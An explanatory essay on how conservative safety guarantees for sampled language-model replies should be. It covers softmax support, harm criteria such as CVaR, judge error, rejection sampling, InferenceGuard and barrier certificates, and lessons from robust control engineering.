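# How conservative should safety guarantees for sampled language model outputs be?

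## What must be specified before a sampled reply can be called safe?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A prompt therefore has a probability distribution over replies, and the same model can refuse a dangerous request once and comply when sent the identical prompt again.

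A safety guarantee for a system that samples its replies is a promise about the distribution of those replies. A developer can promise that no harmful reply will ever occur, that harm will be low on average, that harmful replies will be rare, or that the worst few replies will be tolerable on average. Engineers use "conservatism" to mean the performance or help that a design gives up to guard against cases that are very rare or cannot occur. Stricter promises tend to be more conservative, making the system refuse more requests that it could have answered safely.

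One reply per prompt is a poor guide to the distribution of possible replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A request counted toward the larger figures even if only one of its 10,000 replies was harmful.

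### How a model draws a reply

For each token v the network computes a score z(v), which the field calls a logit. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, a sharper 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and a flatter 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. No temperature above zero gives any token a probability of zero, because an exponential is always positive. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A reply of 500 tokens would then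 almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the model would condition all later tokens on it.

Truncated sampling is the usual remedy. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the toy example at T = 1, setting k = 2 or p = 0.9 removes the third token and raises the probabilities of the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Operators usually apply the temperature before truncating, and the order matters because temperature changes how many tokens it takes to reach p.

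Holtzman and colleagues were trying to improve the quality of generated text rather than its safety. Sampling from the full distribution gave them gibberish, and searching for the most probable text gave them endless repetition. About a dozen truncation rules are now in use. All but two of those listed in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) keep the most likely tokens up to some cutoff. The cutoff doesn't depend on harm, so a harmful continuation that the model rates as likely passes through nearly all of these rules, and rescaling the remaining probabilities makes it slightly more likely than before.

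The probability of a whole reply y = (y₁, …, yₙ) to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens already written:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a reply gets longer. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.45 at each of ten steps, the reply made of those ten tokens would come up about once in 2,900 draws. Even the most typical long reply is rare, so nobody can check a model by reading its replies one by one. If any token's probability is zero, the whole product is zero. The replies with a probability above zero form the support of the distribution, and whether a designer can keep every harmful reply out of the support is a separate problem.

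A safety guarantee should specify the sampler's settings. Khanbayov and Kurban ran two common sampling rules on the same small model with shared random draws, so that the two texts stayed identical until the rules first disagreed. Within 1,024 tokens, the texts diverged on 93.5% of 200 prompts. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions hardly differed between the pairs of rules they tested, but the rate of a harm that occurs once in ten thousand replies could change a good deal without moving any benchmark average.

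### The harm score

A safety guarantee limits a harm score C, which a judge gives each reply, with 0 for harmless and higher values for worse. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model, and the published scales have little in common. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores in quarters from 0 to 1, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, added up a harm score token by token and accepted a reply if the total was at most 10. The industry consortium MLCommons uses two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating a dangerous act as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). A reply can condemn an act and still contain working instructions for it. In nine of the benchmark's eleven hazard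 categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation.

The choice of scale limits the choice of criterion. Scores need only put replies in the right order to identify the worst reply or to show whether a reply is over a threshold. Averaging also requires that a reply scoring 100 be as bad as a hundred replies scoring 1 put together. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that reward scores learned from human preferences only rank replies, and that a toxicity score of 0.85 may be intolerable at work and acceptable in a historical study. Fine gradations are also harder to agree on. When nine people rated 40 replies for the MLCommons benchmark, reliability was 0.88 for their final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two component scores.

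Before a reply arrives, its score is uncertain because the reply is sampled at random, the prompt is unknown, and the judge makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues combine these three sources of uncertainty into one distribution. This simplifies the mathematics, but each source has a different remedy.

The random draw is the easiest of the three to handle, because a tester can repeat it as often as the budget allows. Prompts are harder. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make the rewordings adversarial, and the probability of a harmful reply often varied by several orders of magnitude across the rewordings. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had a probability of about one in a million of answering harmfully, but the probability was 19% for the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings.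 A guarantee that averages over prompts must therefore state its population of prompts, and a worst-case guarantee must state its uncertainty set, which is the set of prompts for which the guarantee is supposed to hold.

The judge's mistakes do not average out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the bias for verdicts of the yes-or-no kind. Let θ be the true share of harmful replies, s the probability that the judge flags a harmful reply, and f the probability that it flags a harmless one. Then

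measured rate = s·θ + f·(1 − θ)

Suppose that one reply in a thousand is harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and sampling more replies makes the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The corrected rate is θ = (measured rate − f)/(s − f), where s is the share of harmful replies the judge catches and f is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, both estimated from replies that people have labelled. This works if the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled replies as on the ones under test.

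That condition matters in practice. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges passed 16.4% of harmful replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as harmful. If those rates had held in the benchmark's attack runs, the judges would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies there, but they flagged only 18.65%. The error rate must therefore depend heavily on which replies the judges see. The benchmark's top grade allows at most 0.1% violating replies, so a judge that wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless replies would keep a flawless system from getting that grade.

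Model judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models judge human rights cases, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT raised false alarms more often.

Judges are noisy as well as biased. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in a judge's scores to differences between repeated calls on the same item. Averaging over repeated calls removes that part, but *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that it does not remove the effect of choosing one particular model, temperature or scoring method. Whether the judge or the random draw of the reply contributes more variation depends on what is held fixed. *CyclicJudge* (2026) traces more than 94% of the variance in a chatbot benchmark to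 differences between judges, whereas in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) sampling the reply produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much noise as judging it. These results are compatible because the office benchmark re-ran one fixed panel of judges, so a constant bias in that panel could not show up as noise. Both studies scored the quality of replies, and harm scores may behave differently.

### Four criteria and one example

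For now, fix the prompt and trust the judge, so that only the random draw remains.

The worst-case criterion is the maximum of C(x, y) over all replies y with P(y | x) > 0. It is also called minimax, because a designer who follows it chooses the system with the lowest maximum. Almost-sure safety is the special case in which harmful replies have probability zero. Since there are only finitely many replies up to a given length, this is equivalent to a maximum of 0.

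The expected-risk criterion requires the average cost of a reply to stay within a budget d, so that E[C] = Σ P(y | x)·C(x, y) ≤ d. Ji and colleagues compare this with a stricter requirement, that the cost of a reply stay within d with probability one. In their experiments, rival methods that balanced safety cost against usefulness through a fixed penalty had reasonable average costs but still exceeded the limit on individual replies.

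A chance constraint limits how often C exceeds a threshold τ: P(C > τ) ≤ δ, where δ is the violation probability. Angell and colleagues estimate probabilities of this type for each request.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm score of the worst fraction α of replies:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the quantile, the lowest score that at least a fraction u of the replies fall at or below. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, uses the same convention and constrains CVaR by setting a ceiling on it. Many authors, including Chen and colleagues, label the measure from the other end, so their CVaR at level 0.99 corresponds to α = 0.01 here. Someone must also choose α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a single model that accepts α as a setting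 at run time, but leaves open how a designer should set it.

A prompt might produce a harmless reply (C = 0) with probability 0.989, a mildly harmful one (C = 1) with probability 0.01, and a severely harmful one (C = 100) with probability 0.001. The mean of C is 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.11, the probability of any harm is 1.1%, and the maximum is 100. The worst 1% of replies consists of all the severe ones, which make up 0.1% of replies, and enough mild ones to fill the remaining 0.9%. Their average is (0.001 × 100 + 0.009 × 1)/0.01 = 10.9.

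That calculation counts only nine tenths of the mild replies. The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* calls this splitting the atom of probability at the cutoff. Without the split, the average would cover every reply that scores 1 or more, which is 1.1% of all replies, and would come to 10. The split matters because judges usually score in steps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the theory for such stepwise distributions.

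The criteria respond differently to changes in the severe reply. The table shows what happens when that reply becomes ten times rarer, with the lost probability going to harmless replies, and then ten times worse.

| | Original example | Severe reply ten times rarer | Severe reply ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, E[C] | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Probability of any harm, P(C > 0) | 1.1% | 1.01% | 1.1% |
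| Probability of severe harm, P(C > 1) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Average of the worst 1%, CVaR | 10.9 | 1.99 | 100.9 |
| Maximum | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

A safeguard that stops nine out of ten severe replies leaves the maximum unchanged and barely lowers the probability of any harm, because most harmful replies are mild. But the mean and the CVaR both fall by more than four fifths. If the severe reply gets worse instead, the probability limited by the chance constraint stays the same at either threshold. The original system meets a budget of d = 0.2 on the mean and a 1% limit on severe harm but violates a 1% limit on any harm, so the developer can decide whether it passes by choosing the criterion.

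### Refusals and units

If a refusal scores 0, a system that refuses every request meets all four criteria at any level, because its mean, probability of harm, CVaR and maximum are all 0. As Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Refusals usually do score 0; Chen and colleagues assume this, and a clear refusal gets 0 on both scales under the MLCommons rules. Some refusals arguably do harm, for instance when someone asks what to do about an overdose, and a judge could give such a refusal a positive score, though under the common scales it does not get one.

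Partial refusal is no better as a test of a criterion. If the system in the example refuses at random nine times out of ten, the mean drops to 0.011, the probability of any harm to 0.11% and the CVaR to 1.1, although the replies that get through are as dangerous as before. The maximum stays at 100 unless the system refuses every time. So a figure on any of these criteria means little without a figure for lost help. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the rate of over-refusal, meaning refusals of requests that the model could have answered safely. How much help real systems lose in this way has to be measured.

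Finally, a guarantee must specify whether it covers a token, a reply, a conversation, or all of a service's replies in a day. The same probability of harm means very different things at each level. Angell and colleagues calculate that a service with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of harm, should expect one harmful reply daily. If the replies are sampled independently, the chance of at least one harmful reply on a given day is 63%.

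Twenty independent draws from the worked example would have a 20% probability of containing at least one harmful reply. This calculation does not apply to the turns of a conversation, because each reply depends on what came before and the user reacts to it. Angell and colleagues note that extending their estimates to conversations would also require a model of the user. The MLCommons benchmark covers only single exchanges, and Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately.

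If replies are drawn independently, a CVaR limit that is demanding for each reply becomes nearly the same as a limit on the mean when it applies to a day's total. In the example, the average harm of the worst 1% of single replies is about a hundred times the mean. A day of a million independent draws has an expected total harm of 110,000, with about 1,000 severe replies, and the average total on the worst 1% of days would be roughly 118,000, only 8% more. But the draws may not be independent. If a new way around the safeguards spreads among users in one afternoon, the severe replies arrive together, and the worst days are far worse than the average one.

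## Can a worst-case guarantee hold when replies are drawn at random?

A worst-case guarantee for a given prompt covers every reply the model could produce, including those that would come up once in a billion draws. It holds only if every reply above the promised harm score has a probability of exactly zero. Training does not produce such zeros. Software around the model can produce them by blocking replies, but it can block exactly the right replies only if a program can recognise the harm without error, and no such program exists for most of the harms people worry about in a chatbot.

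### The support argument

The argument against worst-case guarantees for sampled text has three premises:

1. The softmax formula gives every token a positive probability at every step.
2. Every string of tokens up to the length limit can therefore occur.
3. Some of those strings would get the highest harm score on the judge's scale.

The maximum harm is therefore the same for every model. One model might write the worst reply in half of all draws and another once in a trillion, and a designer who followed the minimax criterion would have no reason to prefer either. Control engineers run into the same problem with disturbances with no upper limit, such as Gaussian noise.

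*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to training. Fine-tuning changes a model's scores, but the softmax still never returns zero, so every reply that the original model could write remains possible. This includes fine-tuning on human preferences, the usual way of teaching a model to refuse. The support also includes token strings that the model's own tokenizer would never produce. Several token strings can spell the same text, and as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, a softmax model gives all of them a positive probability.

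Premise 1 doesn't quite hold when a computer evaluates the formula. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−104) rounds to zero, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the top score gets a probability of exactly zero. In the 16-bit half-precision format, a gap of a little over 17 is enough. A random number generator that supplies 24 random bits can also return only about 16.8 million different values, so a token with a probability much smaller than one in 16.8 million may fall between two of them and never be drawn.

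Rounding does give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, but not by design. Which tokens get zero depends on the number format and the temperature (going from T = 1 to T = 2 halves every gap between logits). The zeros fall on tokens that make no sense in context, so they rarely exclude harmful continuations, which usually do make sense. Angell and colleagues collected harmful replies by sampling ordinary small models, so all of those replies had nonzero probability even with rounding.

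Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, defeats the argument for a fixed prompt. The support then contains a single reply, which a tester can read, and the worst case is that reply's harm score. The worst case can therefore distinguish careful models from careless ones again. But the guarantee covers only the prompts that someone has tested, since a user who changes one word may get a different reply. Even the same prompt can give two replies on a busy server, because rounding varies slightly with the other requests in the batch and can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

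### What truncation leaves in

Top-k and top-p sampling also give most strings a probability of exactly zero, which breaks the second premise. The conclusion can still hold, because the maximum severity doesn't change if even one of the most severe replies remains possible.

Suppose that a harmful reply depends on four token choices, and that the rest of the reply is nearly certain once the model has made them. At each choice, the most likely token leads towards a refusal and has a probability of 0.85, the token that leads towards the harmful reply has a probability of 0.1, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.05. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the two leading tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.95, so the harmful reply is still possible. Truncation raises its probability from 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, to (0.1/0.95)⁴, or about 1 in 8,100.

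The operator could lower p to 0.85. Only the top token would then survive at these four steps, so this reply would become impossible. The change would also rule out every harmless second choice in a similar position, and it would not block a harmful reply made up of top tokens. The operator also cannot easily find out which replies remain possible, because if two tokens survive at each of 50 steps, the support holds 2⁵⁰ replies, about a million billion.

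*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) derives a more refined truncation rule, which keeps tokens that certainly can follow in real text. A model computes its scores from a hidden vector with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot express every distribution and may have to give some probability to a token that never follows. The rule assumes that training has brought the model as close to the true distribution as its dimensions allow. Let p̂ be the model's output and W the matrix that turns hidden vectors into scores. Under that assumption, token i has nonzero true probability if no distribution p has both pᵢ = 0 and Wᵀp = Wᵀp̂. Unlike a simple probability cutoff, the rule can keep an unlikely token and drop a likelier one.

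*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) goes further and replaces the softmax during training with a function that can return exact zeros. The number of zeros depends on the data. Both methods are designed to match the text that people write, some of which is harmful.

### Setting a probability to exactly zero

The direct way to ban a token is to mask it. Before sampling, the software sets the token's score to minus infinity, so the softmax gives it a probability of exactly zero and divides the probability among the remaining tokens. Kim and colleagues use the example of banning the token "bad". The ban is certain to hold, but it distorts the text in a way that discarding replies containing the token would not.

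Suppose a review begins with "not" or "very" with equal probability, and "bad" follows "not" 90% of the time and "very" 10% of the time. If we discard every review in which "bad" comes second, 10% of the remaining reviews begin with "not". If we instead mask "bad" as the second token, half of the reviews still begin with "not", and the model must then continue with a token that used to be unlikely there.

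Banning the token "bad" doesn't rule out the word "bad", because the model can still produce it with positive probability as "b" followed by "ad". To rule out the word, the software has to check characters.

A grammar extends the mask to whole formats. The designer writes formal rules for acceptable output, such as rules that let database queries read records but not delete them. At each step, the software masks every token that could not lead to an output within the rules. In this example, the model can write only read-only queries. This is a full worst-case guarantee because it holds for any model, prompt and random draw.

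A filter on the partial reply is more flexible, since it can run any check on the text so far. It works cleanly when a harmful beginning cannot become harmless. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines sets of replies that are closed under extension: if a reply belongs to the set, so does every longer reply that begins with it. If the harmful replies form such a set, the filter can block any token that would complete a harmful beginning. It can always end the reply safely, though possibly in the middle of a sentence, because the text so far is not in the set.

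Many harms are not closed under extension. A reply may quote a racist slogan in its first line and rebut it in the next ten, and a filter that cuts the reply off at the slogan blocks a useful answer.

Exact methods work best when the harm occurs because a machine acts on an exact string. A short program can recognise a payment above a limit or a command outside an approved list, and the receiving machine will not act on a paraphrase. Secrets are harder to protect because, even if a filter keeps a password from appearing as written, the model might write it backwards and a human reader could recover it. Instructions for making a poison or encouragement to self-harm can take endlessly many forms, and whether a given text is harmful depends on its meaning and often on the reader, so the filter needs a judge. Decoders that drop tokens with high predicted harm also give some outputs a probability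 of exactly zero, but which outputs those are depends on the predictor.

### Drawing until a check passes

A simple way to enforce any check on a finished reply is rejection sampling, which means drawing a reply, discarding it if it fails, and drawing again. Kim and colleagues build their system, GUARD, around this procedure. Every reply it returns has passed the check, but it would run forever if no acceptable reply had a positive probability. The softmax gives every possible reply a positive probability. This makes an unfiltered model fail the worst-case criterion, but it also means that rejection sampling can eventually draw an acceptable reply if one exists.

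Rejection sampling from the original model gives exactly the distribution a designer would want, which is the model's own replies with the failing ones removed. Kim and colleagues show that training cannot always produce a model with this distribution. They imagine a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a check that passes only correct solutions. A next-token model with the same distribution as the passing replies would give a puzzle a positive probability only if the puzzle had a solution. Computing that probability would therefore be a fast way to tell whether a solution exists, which no fast program can do for these puzzles if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

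The price of rejection sampling is the number of draws. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to contain the string "amazing". One draw in about 435 passed. They then trained a second model to imitate the passing texts and sampled from that model instead, which raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416. The second model is only an approximation, so some distortion comes in. They prove that

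KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate)

Here g is the ideal distribution, a′ is the second model, and g′ is the distribution left after removing failing replies from a′. KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and is never negative. Bringing a′ closer to g therefore limits both the distortion and the average number of replies that must be drawn to get one that passes. Asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became more alike and the word clustered near the beginning.

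In their other experiment, a story with a gloomy opening had to end happily, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306. A story passed if a sentiment classifier gave it a score above 0.98. All the stories passed, so the guarantee held, but it covered only the classifier's score. A guarantee against harmful replies would likewise cover only a classifier's score. Kim and colleagues propose safety and jailbreaks as applications of GUARD but did not test either.

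Rejection sampling with a fallible judge can fail when most of the model's replies are harmful. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, makes independent mistakes from one draw to the next. If the model writes a harmful reply once in a thousand draws, rejection sampling lowers the rate to about one in 10,000. This takes little extra computation, since nearly every first draw passes. But if a jailbreak makes 99% of draws harmful, the sampler keeps drawing until something passes, and 91% of what passes is harmful. A system that refused after the first flagged reply would show the user a harmful one in only 9.9% of cases. Retrying is harmless when the check is exact, but with a fallible judge it gives harmful replies more chances to pass, so the designer should limit the number of attempts.

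### InferenceGuard

InferenceGuard is the decoding method of Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, the journal version of their 2025 paper. It leaves the model's weights alone and aims at almost-sure safety. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, and it has three parts:

1. The reply starts with a safety budget of 10. Each token's harm score comes off the budget, and the decoder keeps track of the remainder along with the text so far.
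2. A finished reply gets a task cost, which is lower for more helpful replies. If the reply has used up its budget, it gets a very large penalty n instead.
3. The decoder looks for the tokens that minimise the expected cost.

The right next token depends on how much of the budget earlier tokens have used. The running budget gives the decoder a record of this, so a limit on the whole reply becomes an ordinary minimisation, solved step by step.

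The almost-sure theorem takes n, the penalty for an over-budget reply, to infinity. It assumes that the best policy (a rule for choosing tokens) still has a finite expected cost. Any over-budget reply with a positive probability under this policy would make the expected cost infinite, so every over-budget reply must have probability zero. The proof is correct, but it relies heavily on the finite-cost assumption. Plain softmax sampling would not satisfy that assumption, since it always gives some over-budget string a positive probability. The theorem therefore applies to a decoder that picks tokens by their consequences instead of sampling freely. Because adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, a finite penalty would also be enough, as long as it exceeds the task cost of some reply within the budget.

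No one can compute the best policy over all possible replies, so the practical version searches for a good reply instead. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter, and repeats. One variant scores the partial replies directly. The other uses a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that predicts from the model's hidden state whether the finished reply will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. Ji and colleagues tested both variants on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety prompts, using Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3.

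| | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Within budget, model alone | 29.47% | 75.89% |
| Within budget, InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 99.7% |
| Within budget, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 100% |
| Seconds per reply, model alone | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Seconds per reply, InferenceGuard with critic | 71 | 39 |

These are large improvements, and on Beaver the helpfulness score also rose, from 5.83 to 10.27. But about one in eleven Alpaca replies broke a limit that, according to the theorem, should hold almost surely. The theorem covers the exact optimum, whereas the search is limited to continuations sampled from the model, and the critic can score them wrongly. Alpaca produces few safe continuations. If no candidate is acceptable after the permitted retries, the algorithm continues with the candidates it has. A hard guarantee would need a different rule at that point, such as a fixed refusal.

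The 100% for Beaver is also limited evidence, because it covers only the test replies, and even a few thousand replies without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of around one in a thousand. More importantly, the same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so a harmful reply that it scored too low would have counted as safe. A reply can also get a low cost score without being good. A rival method that also relied on the cost model kept 98.4% of Beaver's replies within budget, but it wrote ungrammatical fragments and had a helpfulness score of 0.01.

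The abstract of the first version presented an approach that "ensures LLMs generate safe responses almost surely". In a later version, the approach "aims to" do so, and the formal guarantee holds "w.r.t. the given cost model" and "with sufficiently large penalties". Only the later wording is accurate. Both versions explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", although the theorem gives a probability of exactly one for an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

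### Certificates on the hidden state

Another group of methods borrows barrier functions from control engineering. A barrier function measures how far a system is from an unsafe region, and the controller steps in when the distance shrinks too fast. For a language model, the system is the hidden state, the list of numbers the network passes from layer to layer before computing token scores.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most demanding version of this guarantee. It treats the depth of the network as time, so that each token's hidden state traces a smooth path. A toxicity classifier scores the last token's state, and the clearance h is the distance between that score and a threshold. Earlier barrier filters kept h at or above zero, so it could stay just above zero. Singh and colleagues add a barrier Lyapunov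 function, a penalty that grows without limit as h falls towards a chosen margin ε. At each moment, their filter makes the smallest change to the first token's state that keeps the penalty under control. They prove that h never falls below the lower of its starting value and a target level, both of which are above ε.

The proof requires the following:

- The classifier is smooth. For one that is not, a smooth stand-in will do if its error is smaller than the margin.
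- Changes to the first token's state can push the last token's state in any direction. Someone has to check this for the actual weights.
- The classifier's score responds to small changes in the state, which rules out the neighbourhood of its peaks and troughs.
- The prompt starts with enough clearance, and if it starts below the target level, the clearance is already rising fast enough.
- The filter can make corrections of any size and updates them continuously.

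The guarantee no longer applies if the state leaves the region where these conditions hold. The model of the transformer also omits separate layers, finite precision and the random sampling of tokens. The last omission is decisive for a worst-case guarantee on sampled text, because the certificate limits a classifier's score on the hidden state, but the softmax then turns that state into a distribution that gives every token a positive probability.

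Singh and colleagues say they make no claims about deployed models. Their simulation has two tokens moving on a circle. In 150 runs without disturbances, none crossed the toxicity threshold, but 1.3% breached the margin that the theorem protects, probably because the simulated filter updates in steps rather than continuously. The new filter's median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an earlier barrier filter, but its corrections were about 56 times as large. Under moderate adversarial disturbances, the new filter crossed the threshold in 18% of runs and the older one in 55%.

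*BarrierSteer* (2026), which also steers hidden states away from a learned unsafe region, rules out a worst-case guarantee because one would require a classifier that matched the safety of the text perfectly for every prompt and reply. Safety data are finite, and a hidden state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text after the later layers and random sampling. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper bound on the risk that holds with high probability for a given model configuration, rather than in the worst case, and selects decoding settings that keep the risk below a chosen threshold.

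## What did control engineering learn about designing for the worst case?

Control engineers turned to worst-case design in the late 1970s and 1980s, after learning that the controller with the best average performance could become unstable when the real machine differed very slightly from the model. Over the following decades they found that worst-case designs often sacrificed performance to guard against cases that could not occur, and sometimes failed badly just outside the cases they covered. Much of the later work limits the probability of failure instead, including when random disturbances have no upper bound.

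### Why engineers adopted worst-case design

In the 1970s the standard theory of optimal control was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The engineer writes a linear model of the machine, assumes Gaussian noise, and sets a penalty that grows with the squares of the deviation from the target and the control effort. The engineer then derives the controller with the lowest expected penalty. This means judging a design by its mean penalty, much as a developer using the expected-risk criterion judges a chatbot by its mean harm.

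Optimal controllers that can measure the machine's full state are guaranteed to stay stable even if the actuator is barely more than half as strong as the model assumes. But most real controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that optimal controllers that do this have no guaranteed margin for such modeling errors.

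The proof is a single example, an unstable machine with two state variables and one actuator. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by the strength that the model assumes, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The machine can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(d·f), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on deviations relative to control effort, and σ is the assumed intensity of the disturbances. At q = σ = 1, an actuator 5.6% stronger than assumed makes the machine unstable. At q = σ = 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough. Even the most favourable settings tolerate an error of less than 6.25%. Each of these controllers still has the lowest possible expected cost for its model and weights. Doyle added that engineers often raised q and σ as a rule of thumb to make a design less sensitive, but in this example raising them makes it more sensitive.

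The expected cost averages over the noise but assumes the model is correct, so it doesn't reflect errors in the model. Similarly, a chatbot's average harm score on a fixed list of prompts averages over the random draws but doesn't account for other wordings of the prompts. Doyle concluded only that LQG designers had to test the margins of each design. Researchers in robust control went further and included model error in the design problem. The designer specifies how wrong the model may be as a set of possible machines, called the uncertainty set, and looks for one controller that keeps every machine in the set stable.

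### Where conservatism comes from

How much performance a worst-case guarantee sacrifices depends on the uncertainty set, and engineers tend to make the set too large. Chen and Zhou (1998), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, identify this overbounding as a reason worst-case measures of robustness are conservative. It often happens because the designer gives each parameter its own interval. For instance, an aircraft's lift and engine thrust both fall as it climbs, but a set with a separate interval for each includes sea-level thrust combined with high-altitude lift. Designing for that set can then reduce the controller's performance in order to cover a combination that cannot occur.

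Finding the exact worst case over a set is often NP-hard, as Chen and Zhou note, which means that no known method is fast on all large instances. Engineers therefore compute an upper bound instead, and any gap between that bound and the true worst case makes the design more cautious than it needs to be.

Separate intervals also commit the designer to the case in which every parameter is at its worst at the same moment. If the parameters vary independently, this hardly ever happens. Bertsimas and Sim (2004) proposed limiting how many can be bad at once, and called the limit Γ the budget of uncertainty. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) writes the resulting set, for n uncertain costs, as

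cᵢ = ĉᵢ + (c̄ᵢ − ĉᵢ)·δᵢ, with 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1 and δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ Γ

where ĉᵢ is the normal value of cost i and c̄ᵢ its worst value. With Γ = 0 every cost is normal, and with Γ = n every cost can be at its worst, as in the ordinary worst-case problem.

Suppose ten machines share a power supply. Each normally draws 10 kW, but may draw anything from 5 to 15 kW. The supply must provide 150 kW to cover every combination. With a budget of Γ, it must provide 100 + 5Γ kW. The last column of the table gives the chance that the load exceeds the supply if the ten loads are independent and every value between 5 and 15 kW is equally likely.

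| Budget Γ | Supply needed | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 kW | 50% |
| 3 | 115 kW | 5.0% |
| 5 | 125 kW | 0.25% |
| 6 | 130 kW | 0.03% |
| 10 | 150 kW | 0 |

Holding half of the worst-case reserve reduces the chance of an overload to one in 400. With more machines, a smaller share of the reserve is enough, because independent deviations increasingly cancel out. If the deviations are independent and symmetric around the normal value, the chance of exceeding the budget Γ is at most exp(−Γ²/2n) for n machines. With 100 machines and Γ = 30, this upper bound is 1.1%, and the supply is 15% above the normal load instead of 50%.

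The budget also keeps the computation manageable. For shortest-path problems, *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* reports that solving the budgeted version takes about as much work as solving n ordinary problems. The method is still in use. *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) applies it to shop prices, so that the seller need not plan for demand going wrong for every product at once. Raising Γ does not always add protection. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that in some problems the best decision stops changing once Γ passes a threshold.

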